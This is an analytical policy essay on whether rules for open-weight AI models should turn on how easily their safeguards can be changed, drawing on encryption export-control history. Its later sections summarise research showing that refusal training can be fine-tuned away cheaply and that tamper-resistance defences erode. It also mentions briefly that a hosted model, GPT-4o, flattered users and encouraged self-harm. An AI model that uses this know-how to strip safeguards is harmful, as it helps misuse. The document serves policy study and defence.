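# Whether the modifiability of safeguards is the right basis for controlling open model weights

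## What are open weights, and what tests could decide whether to restrict them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have released such models, and OpenAI did so in August 2025 for the first time in six years. Other models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers their developers control, and people use them over the internet. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so governments have had to consider whether some releases should require permission.

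A rule restricting open weights could depend on how easily people can change a model's safeguards, meaning any measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. It could instead depend on what the model can do without them, or on whether people can already get the same capability elsewhere. Export rules for encryption software are a precedent for the first test, since they exempt mass-market products partly on condition that users cannot easily change the cryptography.

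### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A large model has billions of weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

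The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how developers produce the weights through training. In the first stage, pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little tendency to withhold any of it.

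Fine-tuning is further training of the same sort, done afterwards on a much smaller set of examples, and it changes the same numbers. A developer might fine-tune a model on radiology images, or on conversations that human raters have scored for helpfulness.

Refusal training is one use of fine-tuning. The developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, until it also declines similar requests that were not in the training data. This changes how the model responds but does not necessarily remove the knowledge it would have used to answer. Because fine-tuning is a general technique, people who download the weights can also use it to adapt the model to legal drafting or to a language the developer neglected, or to train it to comply with requests it used to refuse. How much effort it takes to undo the refusals is an empirical question.

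People often loosely call these models "open source", but most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code. Someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model without either.

### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on the host's servers, which receive the user's request and send back only the answer, so the weights never leave. Because the host controls the servers, it can add safeguards that are separate from the model. For example, it can use filters, which are programs that read the request and the draft answer and can block either one. The host can also keep records and check them for signs of abuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes such an arrangement for Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic monitored use of the model and kept customer data for 30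 days so that staff could study jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request to get past the safeguards.

A host can also ban users. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that total covers breaches of any of its terms, so it is weak evidence of how many of those users meant serious harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse.

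None of this applies to a copy on someone else's computer. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model, but the developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but the downloader can run the model without it, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that switching it off is trivial.

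A downloaded model keeps whatever the developer trained into its weights. This includes refusal training, so the model still refuses if the user changes nothing. It also includes the effects of data filtering. If the developer kept certain material on viruses out of pre-training, the model never learned it. These safeguards stay in place unless someone alters the weights. A model's tamper resistance is the degree to which they survive deliberate attempts to remove them.

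Some companies offer an arrangement in between, letting customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* treats this as a stage on the way to full release, and the company sells such a service, called Tinker. Customers bring their own data and training methods, while the provider can still monitor what they do and cut off their access. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows more misuse than question-and-answer access. So a model can be modifiable without being downloadable, and a rule about one property doesn't automatically cover the other.

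### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights later that year and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

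Governments are in the same position. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein recounts. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order could be carried out and then reversed, which would not be possible for a model that people had already copied onto their own disks.

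Hosting sites can delete a model's page. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but it does not stop a motivated person from finding a copy that someone has kept or posted elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, observes that one person who strips a model's safeguards can pass the result to many others, who then need no skill in fine-tuning. It calls release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. Any restriction on the weights themselves therefore has to come before publication, when officials have only forecasts and test results to go on.

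Export controls are one existing way of deciding beforehand. These laws require a government licence before someone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad, and in the United States they also cover disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products with military uses, and apply them through their own national laws. It is voluntary, has no treaty behind it, and has no formal way of enforcing compliance (NTI, *Wassenaar Arrangement*). The exemption for mass-market encryption is in the information-security part of the dual-use list. For open models, Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights,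 but only at the right chokepoints.

### Three tests in one notation

The three possible grounds for a rule are easier to compare when written in the same terms. Suppose we score a model by the percentage it completes of a fixed set of harmful tasks, such as steps in breaking into a computer network. Let h(M, b) be the best score that a person with budget b can get from model M. The budget covers computing, data, hired expertise and time, but for simplicity we can treat it as money. The person may use or modify the model in any way, including rewording the requests, fine-tuning it and connecting it to other software. At b = 0, the person simply asks the model, as released, to do the tasks.

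Someone with more money can always do what someone with less could do, so h never falls as b grows. For a model with good refusal training, the curve of h against b starts low because the model declines most of the tasks. How high it rises depends on what the model can do for someone who works at it. The height of the curve at a given budget is the model's worst-case capability at that budget. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports an attempt to find a point on such a curve. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the result. Any such attempt gives a lower bound on h, since a better method might have scored higher.

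Under a **modifiability test**, the regulator looks at how fast h rises from b = 0. One way to make that exact is to pick a small budget b₁ and a tolerance d, and to restrict the model if

h(M, b₁) − h(M, 0) > d.

Under a **capability test**, the regulator picks a budget b* that a real attacker might have, along with a threshold T, and restricts the model if

h(M, b*) ≥ T.

This test does not depend on where the curve starts. When h is hard to measure, a rule may use a proxy, such as the amount of computing used in training.

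An **availability test** needs one more quantity. Let A(b) be the best score that a person with budget b could get without M, from models already released or from any other tool. The regulator restricts M only if

h(M, b) > A(b)

at the budgets that matter. The difference between the two sides is a rough measure of marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It is rough because risk also depends on how many people would try and on how well others can defend themselves.

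The tests can give different results for the same model. Suppose b₁ is $500, d is 20 points, b* is $10,000 and T is 50. Suppose also that a person with $10,000 can already score 60 by other means. The three models below are invented.

| Model | h at $0 | h at $500 | h at $10,000 | Modifiability test | Capability test | Availability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 30 | 35 | Restrict | Release | Release |
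| Q | 55 | 55 | 58 | Release | Restrict | Release |
| R | 5 | 10 | 75 | Release | Restrict | Restrict |

Model P's refusals can be removed cheaply, but removing them exposes little dangerous capability. Model Q never had refusal training, so its curve starts high and stays nearly flat, and spending $500 adds almost nothing. Model R's safeguards withstand a small budget but not a larger one. Some of these verdicts would change with different values of b₁, d, b* and T, which whoever writes the rule has to choose.

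All of this assumes that the person holds the weights. With a hosted model, the host decides which modifications to offer and can stop an attempt partway, so the same weights may give an attacker a lower curve. A rule can also combine the tests. When deciding whether to release its own models, Thinking Machines considers what harmful tasks the models can complete, what happens once the guardrails are removed, and what people can already download.

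### The two questions

The hazard of an open release could come from people's ability to remove the model's refusals or from the capability behind those refusals. In the notation, the first is the rise from h(M, 0) and the second is the height that the curve reaches. If the problem is that refusals can be removed, a developer could address it by making them harder to remove. If the problem is the capability, doing so would at best make the capability harder to reach, and a developer who wanted a safer release would have to change what the model learns.

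The other question is whether a capability test would be a better basis for a rule than a modifiability test. The answer to the first question doesn't settle this one. Officials have to apply a rule before release, with whatever measurements they can get. Someone could believe that capability is the real hazard and still doubt that anyone can measure h well enough, on a realistic budget, to set a threshold. The availability test complicates both questions, because a model may be easy to modify and dangerous once modified, and still add nothing to what people can already download.

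## Why did export rules release mass-market encryption only if users could not easily change it?

Export rules for encryption have used capability, modifiability and availability tests at different times. In December 1998 the Wassenaar states agreed the Cryptography Note, which exempted retail products if their encryption stayed within a strength limit and users could not easily change it. The governments most likely added the second condition to protect the first, since a strength limit has little effect if the buyer can remove it. This is an inference from the Note's wording and an earlier US rule, because Wassenaar governments negotiate in confidence and the Note contains no reasons. It does not explain why the governments kept the clause about changes when they dropped the strength limit two years later.

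### Key length and an earlier US rule

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A symmetric algorithm uses the same key to scramble the data and to recover it. The key is a string of bits (0s and 1s), so an n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Some algorithms have flaws that offer a shortcut, so key length sets only an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs. But officials could read key length off a specification, and they used it as a proxy for strength. The times below are for an imaginary machine that tries every 40-bit key in one second.

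| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Place in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 second | US fast-track review of retail software, 1996 |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 18 hours | Wassenaar's general threshold, 1998 |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 194 days | Wassenaar's limit for retail products, 1998 to 2000 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10¹⁹ years | No Wassenaar limit for retail products after 2000 |

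In software, key length may be just a setting. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by scientific advisers to the US government, pointed out that users can generally change a manufacturer's default settings. A company could then export a program set to 40 bits, and its customers could reset it to 128.

When the US Commerce Department took over control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department at the end of 1996, it guarded against users changing the encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) allowed a seven-working-day review for retail software that used either the RC2 or RC4 algorithm with keys of at most 40 bits. The software could not let "the user or any other program" alter the encryption mechanism or its range of keys. The company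 had to explain in a cover letter how its programmers had prevented this, and encrypt a test message from the department so that officials could confirm which algorithm the program used. No data could pass through both algorithms, or through either one more than once, presumably because repeated encryption can protect data better than a single 40-bit key.

Retail software that didn't fit these terms could go through a 15-day review instead. The published criteria for that review included no key limit and no ban on alteration. So the ban applied where officials approved software quickly based on a fixed key limit, not where they spent longer reviewing each product. This is the best evidence that such clauses served to protect a key limit.

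The treatment of source code supports the same conclusion. Source code is the text that programmers write and edit, and object code is the compiled form that a computer runs. The one-time review normally covered only object code. To export source code, a company had to state whether it had deleted the encryption routines and all calls to them, or had supplied the routines only as object code. Either step would have let foreign programmers edit the rest of the code but not the encryption.

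The 1996 rule had another requirement about tampering, for products with "key recovery", which gave government officials with legal authority a way to read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. The rule set no key-length limit for these products, but they had to resist attempts to disable the recovery feature, and they could not exchange encrypted data with copies in which someone had disabled it. This requirement is closer to the case of AI safeguards than the key limit is. Officials would accept strong encryption because a built-in feature reduced the harm they feared, so the exemption depended on that feature continuing to work. The 1998 Wassenaar text has no equivalent, although the states may have considered easing controls on key-recovery products that September, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* (2005).

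### The five conditions of 1998

Before 1998 most Wassenaar states did not restrict retail encryption software at all. COCOM, the body through which Western governments coordinated export controls before Wassenaar, had lifted its controls on this software in 1991. Wassenaar continued the policy through its General Software Note, an exemption for software of every kind. Koops lists Australia, France, New Zealand, Russia and the United States as exceptions that kept controls on retail encryption.

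The 33 member states met in Vienna on 2 and 3 December 1998 and replaced this exemption, for encryption, with a narrower one. Under the new Cryptography Note, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Part 2*, a product escaped control only if it met all of these conditions:

- (a) The public can buy it from stock without restriction, in a shop or by mail order, telephone or electronic transaction.
- (b) "The cryptographic functionality cannot easily be changed by the user."
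- (c) Users can install it without substantial further help from the supplier.
- (d) It contains no symmetric algorithm with a key longer than 64 bits.
- (e) The exporting country's authorities can get the details they need to check conditions (a) to (d).

Condition (d) is a capability test that uses key length as a proxy, and condition (b) is a modifiability test. Condition (a) depends on how the supplier sells this product. It resembles an availability test, but an availability test would depend on whether other suppliers sell an equivalent.

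The General Software Note has only two conditions for retail products, and they closely match (a) and (c). The note stopped releasing retail encryption in December 1998, as its text in Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998* shows. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a civil liberties group, blamed the change on US pressure. The governments therefore added three conditions at the same time: a limit on strength (b), a bar on easy changes (d) and a right to check (e).

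In 1998 the Note helped only a narrow range of products. Symmetric encryption with keys of up to 56 bits was already free of control, regardless of who sold it or how easily users could change it. The Note raised that limit to 64 bits for retail products that met all five conditions. The extra eight bits multiplied the number of possible keys by 256, but 64-bit keys were still far shorter than the 128-bit keys that strong products used.

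The closest thing to a record of the talks is second-hand. Gilmore (1998), in *Greg Taylor: preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries*, reposted notes that Greg Taylor of EFA had gathered within two days of the meeting. One set came from someone who had just spoken to Dirk Weicke, a senior adviser at Wassenaar. By that person's account, mass-market software would be allowed 56 bits, while generally available software that met "restrictive tests on end-user re-configurability" would be allowed 64. This account fits the text that the governments later published, and suggests that they made resistance to easy changes one condition for allowing the extra eight bits. But it is one person's summary of a conversation, and it doesn't explain why the governments wanted that condition.

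Taylor had also spoken to Robbie Costmeyer, the Australian defence official who approved export licences. The Australian government thought the General Software Note had only ever covered encryption by oversight, and it saw the new rules as a relaxation. They were a relaxation for Australia, which had never applied the exemption, but the 64-bit limit was a new restriction for any country that had.

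Other exemptions in the same text also depended on limits that manufacturers built into their products. Civilian mobile phones were exempt if they could not encrypt calls end to end. Cordless phones had to meet that condition too, and the manufacturer's specifications had to put their range under 400 metres. The drafters evidently knew that people could extend the range, because the limit applied to "unboosted" operation, but they judged the phone as sold and did not require that users be unable to boost it. Built-in limits therefore did not always come with a requirement that users be unable to change them, and the governments chose to add one in the Cryptography Note.

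### How the 64-bit limit ended

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statements of Understanding and Validity Notes*, the limit in condition (d) applied to software only until 3 December 2000 unless every state agreed to renew it. Sandy Harris, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, saw in 1999 that a single government could therefore end the limit by refusing, and he expected Germany, among others, to do so. In *Re: Wassenaar question* (Harris, 2001), he reported that the condition was gone.

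The governments removed the limit at their plenary of 30 November and 1 December 2000, two days before it would have lapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of the changes made to the List of Dual-Use Goods* (2000) records the deletion of condition (d) and of the note containing its expiry date. The deletion also ended the limit for hardware, which the expiry date had not covered. The summary lists no change to condition (b). It gives no reason for the deletion, and nothing in it suggests that the governments had come to think strong encryption harmless. Because of the expiry date, governments that wanted to keep the limit had to persuade all the others.

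The European Union removed the limit from its regulation in March 2001. The United States followed on 6 June 2002 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002). For the first time, American companies could sell retail products with keys longer than 64 bits to most of the world without a licence.

Exporters still had to send the bureau the technical specifications first. They could then ship immediately to buyers in the EU and eight other countries, and after 30 days to most others. Exports to seven countries that the United States regarded as supporters of terrorism remained restricted. The United States also continued to review encryption products in general before sale, collect reports afterwards and require licenses for certain exports of strong encryption to foreign governments. These controls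 suggest that the government still considered strong encryption a risk.

### What counts as an easy change

Condition (b) remained in force after the limit was removed. In *Notice to exporters 2018/07* (2018), the UK licensing authority explained how it applies the condition. A product normally passes if the user cannot modify the encryption at all. It also passes if the user can switch the encryption on and off or choose from a preset list of algorithms and key sizes, even when choosing is easy. It normally fails if the user can edit, add or remove algorithms, or can pass the encryption work to an outside device such as a hardware security module (a separate machine that holds keys and encrypts data). Source code is unlikely to qualify, because whoever has it can change the algorithms.

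In practice, a product can satisfy (b) and still let users change how it behaves, as long as they can't go beyond the options the manufacturer supplied, which are also the options officials can examine. For example, a product still passes if a customer can strengthen its encryption by switching from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key on the manufacturer's menu.

The on/off switch is acceptable because a customer who turns encryption off has less of what the rules control. That reason does not carry over to AI, since turning off a model's refusals gives the user more of what the rule is meant to prevent. A literal copy of the British guidance would therefore allow a model with an easy switch for its refusals, as long as the developer had supplied the switch.

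Whether a change is easy also depends on who is making it. In its advice on condition (c), the British authority describes a user as normally a member of the public, without the skills of someone in a large organisation's IT department. If the same user applies to condition (b), a product can pass even though a good programmer could patch it. That corresponds to a low value of b₁, the small budget in the modifiability test for models. This standard may be reasonable for a home router, where the concern is mass use, but it would be a poor guide to a model if the concern is a few capable groups, or one person who removes the safeguards and gives the result to everyone else.

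### Products that take encryption from elsewhere

Some products contain little or no encryption but let the customer add it through an open cryptographic interface, which accepts encryption from the customer or another company without the manufacturer's help. For example, an email program might ship without encryption, and the buyer could then add any algorithm through the interface.

US rules treated encryption products with an open interface more strictly than ordinary encryption. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies that had submitted these products for review could export them without a licence to the EU, eight other listed countries and the foreign subsidiaries of US firms, but needed a licence for anywhere else. The June 2002 rule kept this treatment. Companies could export other encryption products of any key length to private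 buyers in most countries 30 days after requesting a review, but could not do so with open-interface products.

If a company controlled what customers could plug into its product, for instance by requiring its own digital signature on each outside component, the Bureau of Industry and Security classed the interface as closed and allowed easier treatment. Products with open and closed interfaces could both work with foreign encryption, but with a closed interface the manufacturer, whom US officials could reach, still decided which foreign encryption the product would accept.

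By 2002, mass-market products no longer had a limit on key length, so the strict treatment could not have been protecting one. It was plausibly meant to protect the review, because officials who examine a product with an open interface learn nothing about the encryption that people will eventually run on it. This too is an inference, since the 2002 rule does not explain the treatment.

A manufacturer may also ship one version of a device to everybody with its encryption locked, and sell a licence key that turns the encryption on. In its current guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not count the locked device among the main controlled encryption products, provided that the lock is secure and the key works only for that device or that customer. If the lock isn't secure, the Bureau treats the device as though the encryption were already on. A model trained to refuse resembles this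 device more than it resembles a 64-bit program, at least where the weights still contain the knowledge the model refuses to share.

### Why published source code goes free

Published source code clearly fails condition (b), because anyone can rewrite it. It is released from control instead under the second entry of the General Software Note, which covers software "in the public domain". In the text that EFA reproduces, this means software made available without restrictions on its further dissemination, even if it is under copyright. In 1998 the governments removed retail encryption from the note's first entry but did not change the second.

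As a result, a company that sells an encryption program from stock, with source code that buyers can edit, may need a licence, while a programmer who posts similar code online for anyone to copy does not, at least under the Wassenaar list. A rule based only on what users could do to the encryption would not treat the programmer more leniently.

Under a 1996 US rule, encryption source code in electronic form stayed under control even after publication. A printed book containing the same code was exempt, though officials reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could scan. The Bureau of Export Administration based the rule on capability, explaining that it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" to encrypt information on a computer, and not for any ideas that the code conveyed.

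By 2002 anyone could export published encryption source code after sending the government a copy or notice of where to find it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that since September 2016 such code has been outside the regulations once its publisher has sent the notice. In March 2021 the bureau dropped the notice requirement, except for "non-standard" cryptography. The law firm Wiley, in *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, explains that this generally means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. Even that exception concerns whether officials know the method rather than how easily users can alter the code.

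The exemption for published code does not cover every product that contains such code. Under both British and American guidance, a new product that uses an open-source encryption library must be assessed as a whole, so it may be controlled even if the library is not. Using a public algorithm such as AES, the standard symmetric cipher, does not by itself exempt a product.

### What the clause protected after 2000

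The governments deleted the 64-bit limit in December 2000 but kept condition (b), which suggests that the condition did not exist only to protect the limit. They may have kept it because it also protects the product's classification. Officials decide whether the Note covers a product based on what they know about its encryption. If buyers can replace the algorithms, they could end up using encryption that the officials did not consider.

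Later guidance supports this reading. British exporters need a new determination if a product's cryptographic functionality changes. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Mass market (Section 740.17)*, a component for an existing retail product can share that product's exemption only if it neither changes the product's encryption nor adds any. In both cases, officials are concerned with whether the product is still the one that was assessed.

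Diplomats may have left (b) in place simply because nobody asked to remove it. Condition (b) may also help separate finished consumer goods from the components developers use to build other products. *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* reports the US bureau's view that most cryptographic libraries and modules will not meet the mass-market criteria. This could be because of (b), or equally because ordinary shoppers do not buy libraries.

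The notation for models helps to separate the jobs of conditions (b) and (d). Let h(M, b) now be the strength of encryption that a user can get from product M with a budget of b for changing it. Officials could check h(M, 0), the key length on the box. Condition (d) capped that number. Condition (b) kept h(M, b₁) close to it for a small budget b₁, so a measurement made before export stayed roughly accurate afterwards. Without (d), condition (b) still keeps the measurement roughly accurate, but the number could be high.

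So (b) has never measured harm. Since 2000, a retail product with a fixed 256-bit cipher has been able to pass, while one with a 128-bit cipher that users can edit normally fails, although the first is stronger as shipped. The rest of the Note is no better as a measure of danger. The US bureau acknowledges that some products can move into the mass-market category because of "the way they are sold". In Britain, a product that interests only a specialised group, such as telecoms engineers or healthcare professionals, would not generally qualify, while a games console with the same algorithm could. That difference has more to do with the product's market than with how useful its encryption would be to a hostile government.

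This limits the Note's value as a precedent for open weights. The Note shows that governments have used a modifiability test and have been able to apply it to consumer goods for more than two decades. But the test originally accompanied a limit on capability and helped to enforce that limit. A rule on weights that copied only (b) would leave the limit out.

### Harmless, or already everywhere

A government can stop controlling a product because it is too weak to matter, or because it is so widespread that control achieves nothing. The 40-, 56- and 64-bit limits reflect the first reason. Officials who rely on it have to measure the product's strength, and they have cause to worry about modification, since a change could turn a weak product into a strong one. If they rely on the second reason, they have to look at the market, and modification hardly matters because anyone who wants the stronger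 version can already get it.

This difference explains much of the odd treatment of source code. A condition like (b) makes sense in an exemption for products that officials have assessed and found acceptable, but it serves no purpose in an exemption for things that everybody can already copy. The Wassenaar text does not contain the governments' reasons for releasing public-domain software, though the US government eventually published its reasons.

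American export law had long included a test called foreign availability. The Export Administration Act of 1979 required officials in some cases to consider whether buyers could get comparable products outside the United States, and if they could, the government might have to relax a control. In November 1996 President Clinton suspended this test for encryption, so an exporter could not win its case by pointing to a foreign competitor. In his order, which the Bureau of Export Administration quotes, he determined that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. He added that the government could not debate the facts about foreign products in public or in court without revealing classified information.

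That position has a reasonable argument behind it. Foreign products may be less convenient or less trusted, and a control can delay the spread of strong encryption into ordinary software even if it does not stop a determined buyer. But because the evidence was secret, nobody outside government could check whether the controls were causing such a delay. The National Research Council recommended a different emphasis the same year, urging the US government to encourage widespread use of cryptography while respecting the legitimate needs of police and intelligence agencies.

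By 2000 the officials writing the export rules were giving commercial reasons for relaxing them. Europe had eased its own controls, and the Commerce Department did not want American companies to be at a disadvantage. Its 2002 rule also refers to privacy, secure electronic commerce and the protection of critical infrastructure. These are arguments that the controls had begun doing too much harm, and officials could accept them while still believing that strong encryption could be dangerous and that controls had some effect.

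The clearest statement that control had become futile is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), published on 7 January. The bureau removed two kinds of published object code from its regulations: mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits, once its maker had classified it properly, and object code whose source code was also public and had met the notice requirement. The bureau determined that the change would "have no effect on export control policy".

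The bureau gave two reasons. First, its rules did not restrict making mass-market encryption software public, and once the software was public, any user anywhere could download it. Since 2002, a company could post this software online without breaking the rules, even if an anonymous person in an embargoed country copied it. Second, far more such software was publicly available than in the mid-1990s. The bureau did not conclude that the software was weak or safe.

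This claim is narrower than the one Clinton had rejected. Foreign availability concerned comparable products from other suppliers, so officials could dispute whether a foreign program was as good. In 2011 the bureau was dealing with the same software that people could download, so it had no comparison to make. This reasoning can justify an exemption for published material, which the US rule of January 2025 on model weights also contained, without any evidence about equivalent products.

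The reasoning works only for software that companies are already free to publish. The bureau could say that control after publication was pointless because it had earlier decided not to control publication. Its determination contains no argument for that earlier decision. Governments face the same decision before anyone releases a model's weights.

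## How easily can safeguards be removed from released weights?

People who hold the weights of an open model can usually remove its refusals for tens or hundreds of dollars of computing, though the largest models cost more to retrain. Developers and researchers have tried to counter this with tamper-resistant training, which aims to make refusals harder to undo, and unlearning, which aims to delete the knowledge the model would otherwise refuse to share. Both mostly failed in independent tests published in 2026. A rule based on how easily users can change the safeguards would therefore treat nearly all open models alike, whether or not they are dangerous.

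### Why refusals are shallow

A model trained to refuse a request still has the knowledge to answer it in its weights. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) explains that an attacker can therefore remove refusals with a small fine-tuning run. The attacker only has to get the model answering again, which takes far less training than teaching it chemistry or hacking.

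Researchers showed in 2023 and 2024 that safeguards are easy to weaken or remove, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* collects the main results. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training with a few harmful examples, and found that even harmless data could weaken it. Yang and colleagues needed about a hundred examples. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Zhan and colleagues undid the safety training of a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service.

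Those models had no special protection against fine-tuning. Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences, so the early results alone are no longer enough to show how easily safeguards can be removed.

### TamperBench

Until recently, each team that proposed a defence tested it with its own attacks and metrics, which made the claims hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied one set of tests to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

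The team used nine kinds of tampering. Two imitated a well-meaning user who fine-tunes a model on harmless data. Six retrained the model on harmful material. The last disturbed the model's internal signals as it ran, without changing the weights.

The team measured safety with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, so its harmful answers were probably of little use.

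At least one attack on each of the 21 models produced a harmfulness score above 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The finished version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model, but in the Llama 3 family the finished models did slightly worse than the base models. Larger models were not better protected. In a smaller trial on two larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version under the same attack.

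TAR, which was trained against simulated attacks, resisted attacks best of the defended models. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, TAR scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. Another defence, CRL, kept the model useful and made it less harmful after well-meaning fine-tuning (0.26, against 0.35 without the defence), but it made almost no difference against malicious fine-tuning.

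Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences badly damaged the Llama models' general ability without stopping attackers from getting harmful answers.

### Why defences erode under longer training

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Few Steps Further* that so many defences fail because the developer has to decide before release which modifications to prepare for, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. They surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025. Most try to stop the model from learning to comply with harmful requests. The rest let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

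One common design, slightly simplified, trains the model to find the weights θ that minimise

max L(θ + δ), over all changes δ in a set Δ.

Here L is a loss, a number that is low when the model refuses harmful requests and still does ordinary work well. Δ is the set of changes to the weights that the developer has prepared for, which are usually small. The developer trains the model to find weights at which L stays low even under the worst change in Δ. This training does not address changes outside Δ, and an attacker can make such changes by continuing to train the model.

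Other designs have similar weaknesses. Some developers simulate a short attack during training, but the resulting protection may not hold against a longer one. Others train the model so that learning harmful tasks also reduces its general ability, but further training may break that link. Developers cannot maintain any of these protections after they release the weights.

To test the argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences separately to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then ran the same harmful fine-tuning on every defended model at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Each of the 72 runs made three passes through the data. The researchers deliberately did not tailor the attack to any particular defence.

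All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, though the smallest rise was 0.022. The defences made almost no difference to the final scores on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528. Results on the other models varied more, as these four runs at the highest learning rate show.

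| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Capability here is the share of correct answers on 600 questions from four standard tests. With Vaccine, the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make general ability collapse under harmful training, but ability fell only slightly. VAA on Qwen3 arguably worked, since the attacked model's capability fell to roughly the level of random guessing on four-choice questions.

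VAA on Zephyr is the real exception, because harmfulness stayed low at every learning rate. However, the defense reduced Zephyr's capability, which started at 0.664 in the undefended model. Each setting was run only once, on one dataset and for only three passes, so nobody knows whether VAA would have held on Zephyr under a longer attack.

### Deleting the knowledge instead

Tse and colleagues say tamper-resistant training is meant to make the effort of removing safeguards closer to that of full retraining than to that of a few steps of fine-tuning. In the notation for the three tests, that would keep the curve h(M, b) low until b is large. Unlearning is more ambitious because it is meant to lower the curve's maximum. If the knowledge is gone, removing the model's refusals exposes little. Unlike data filtering, unlearning is applied to a finished model.

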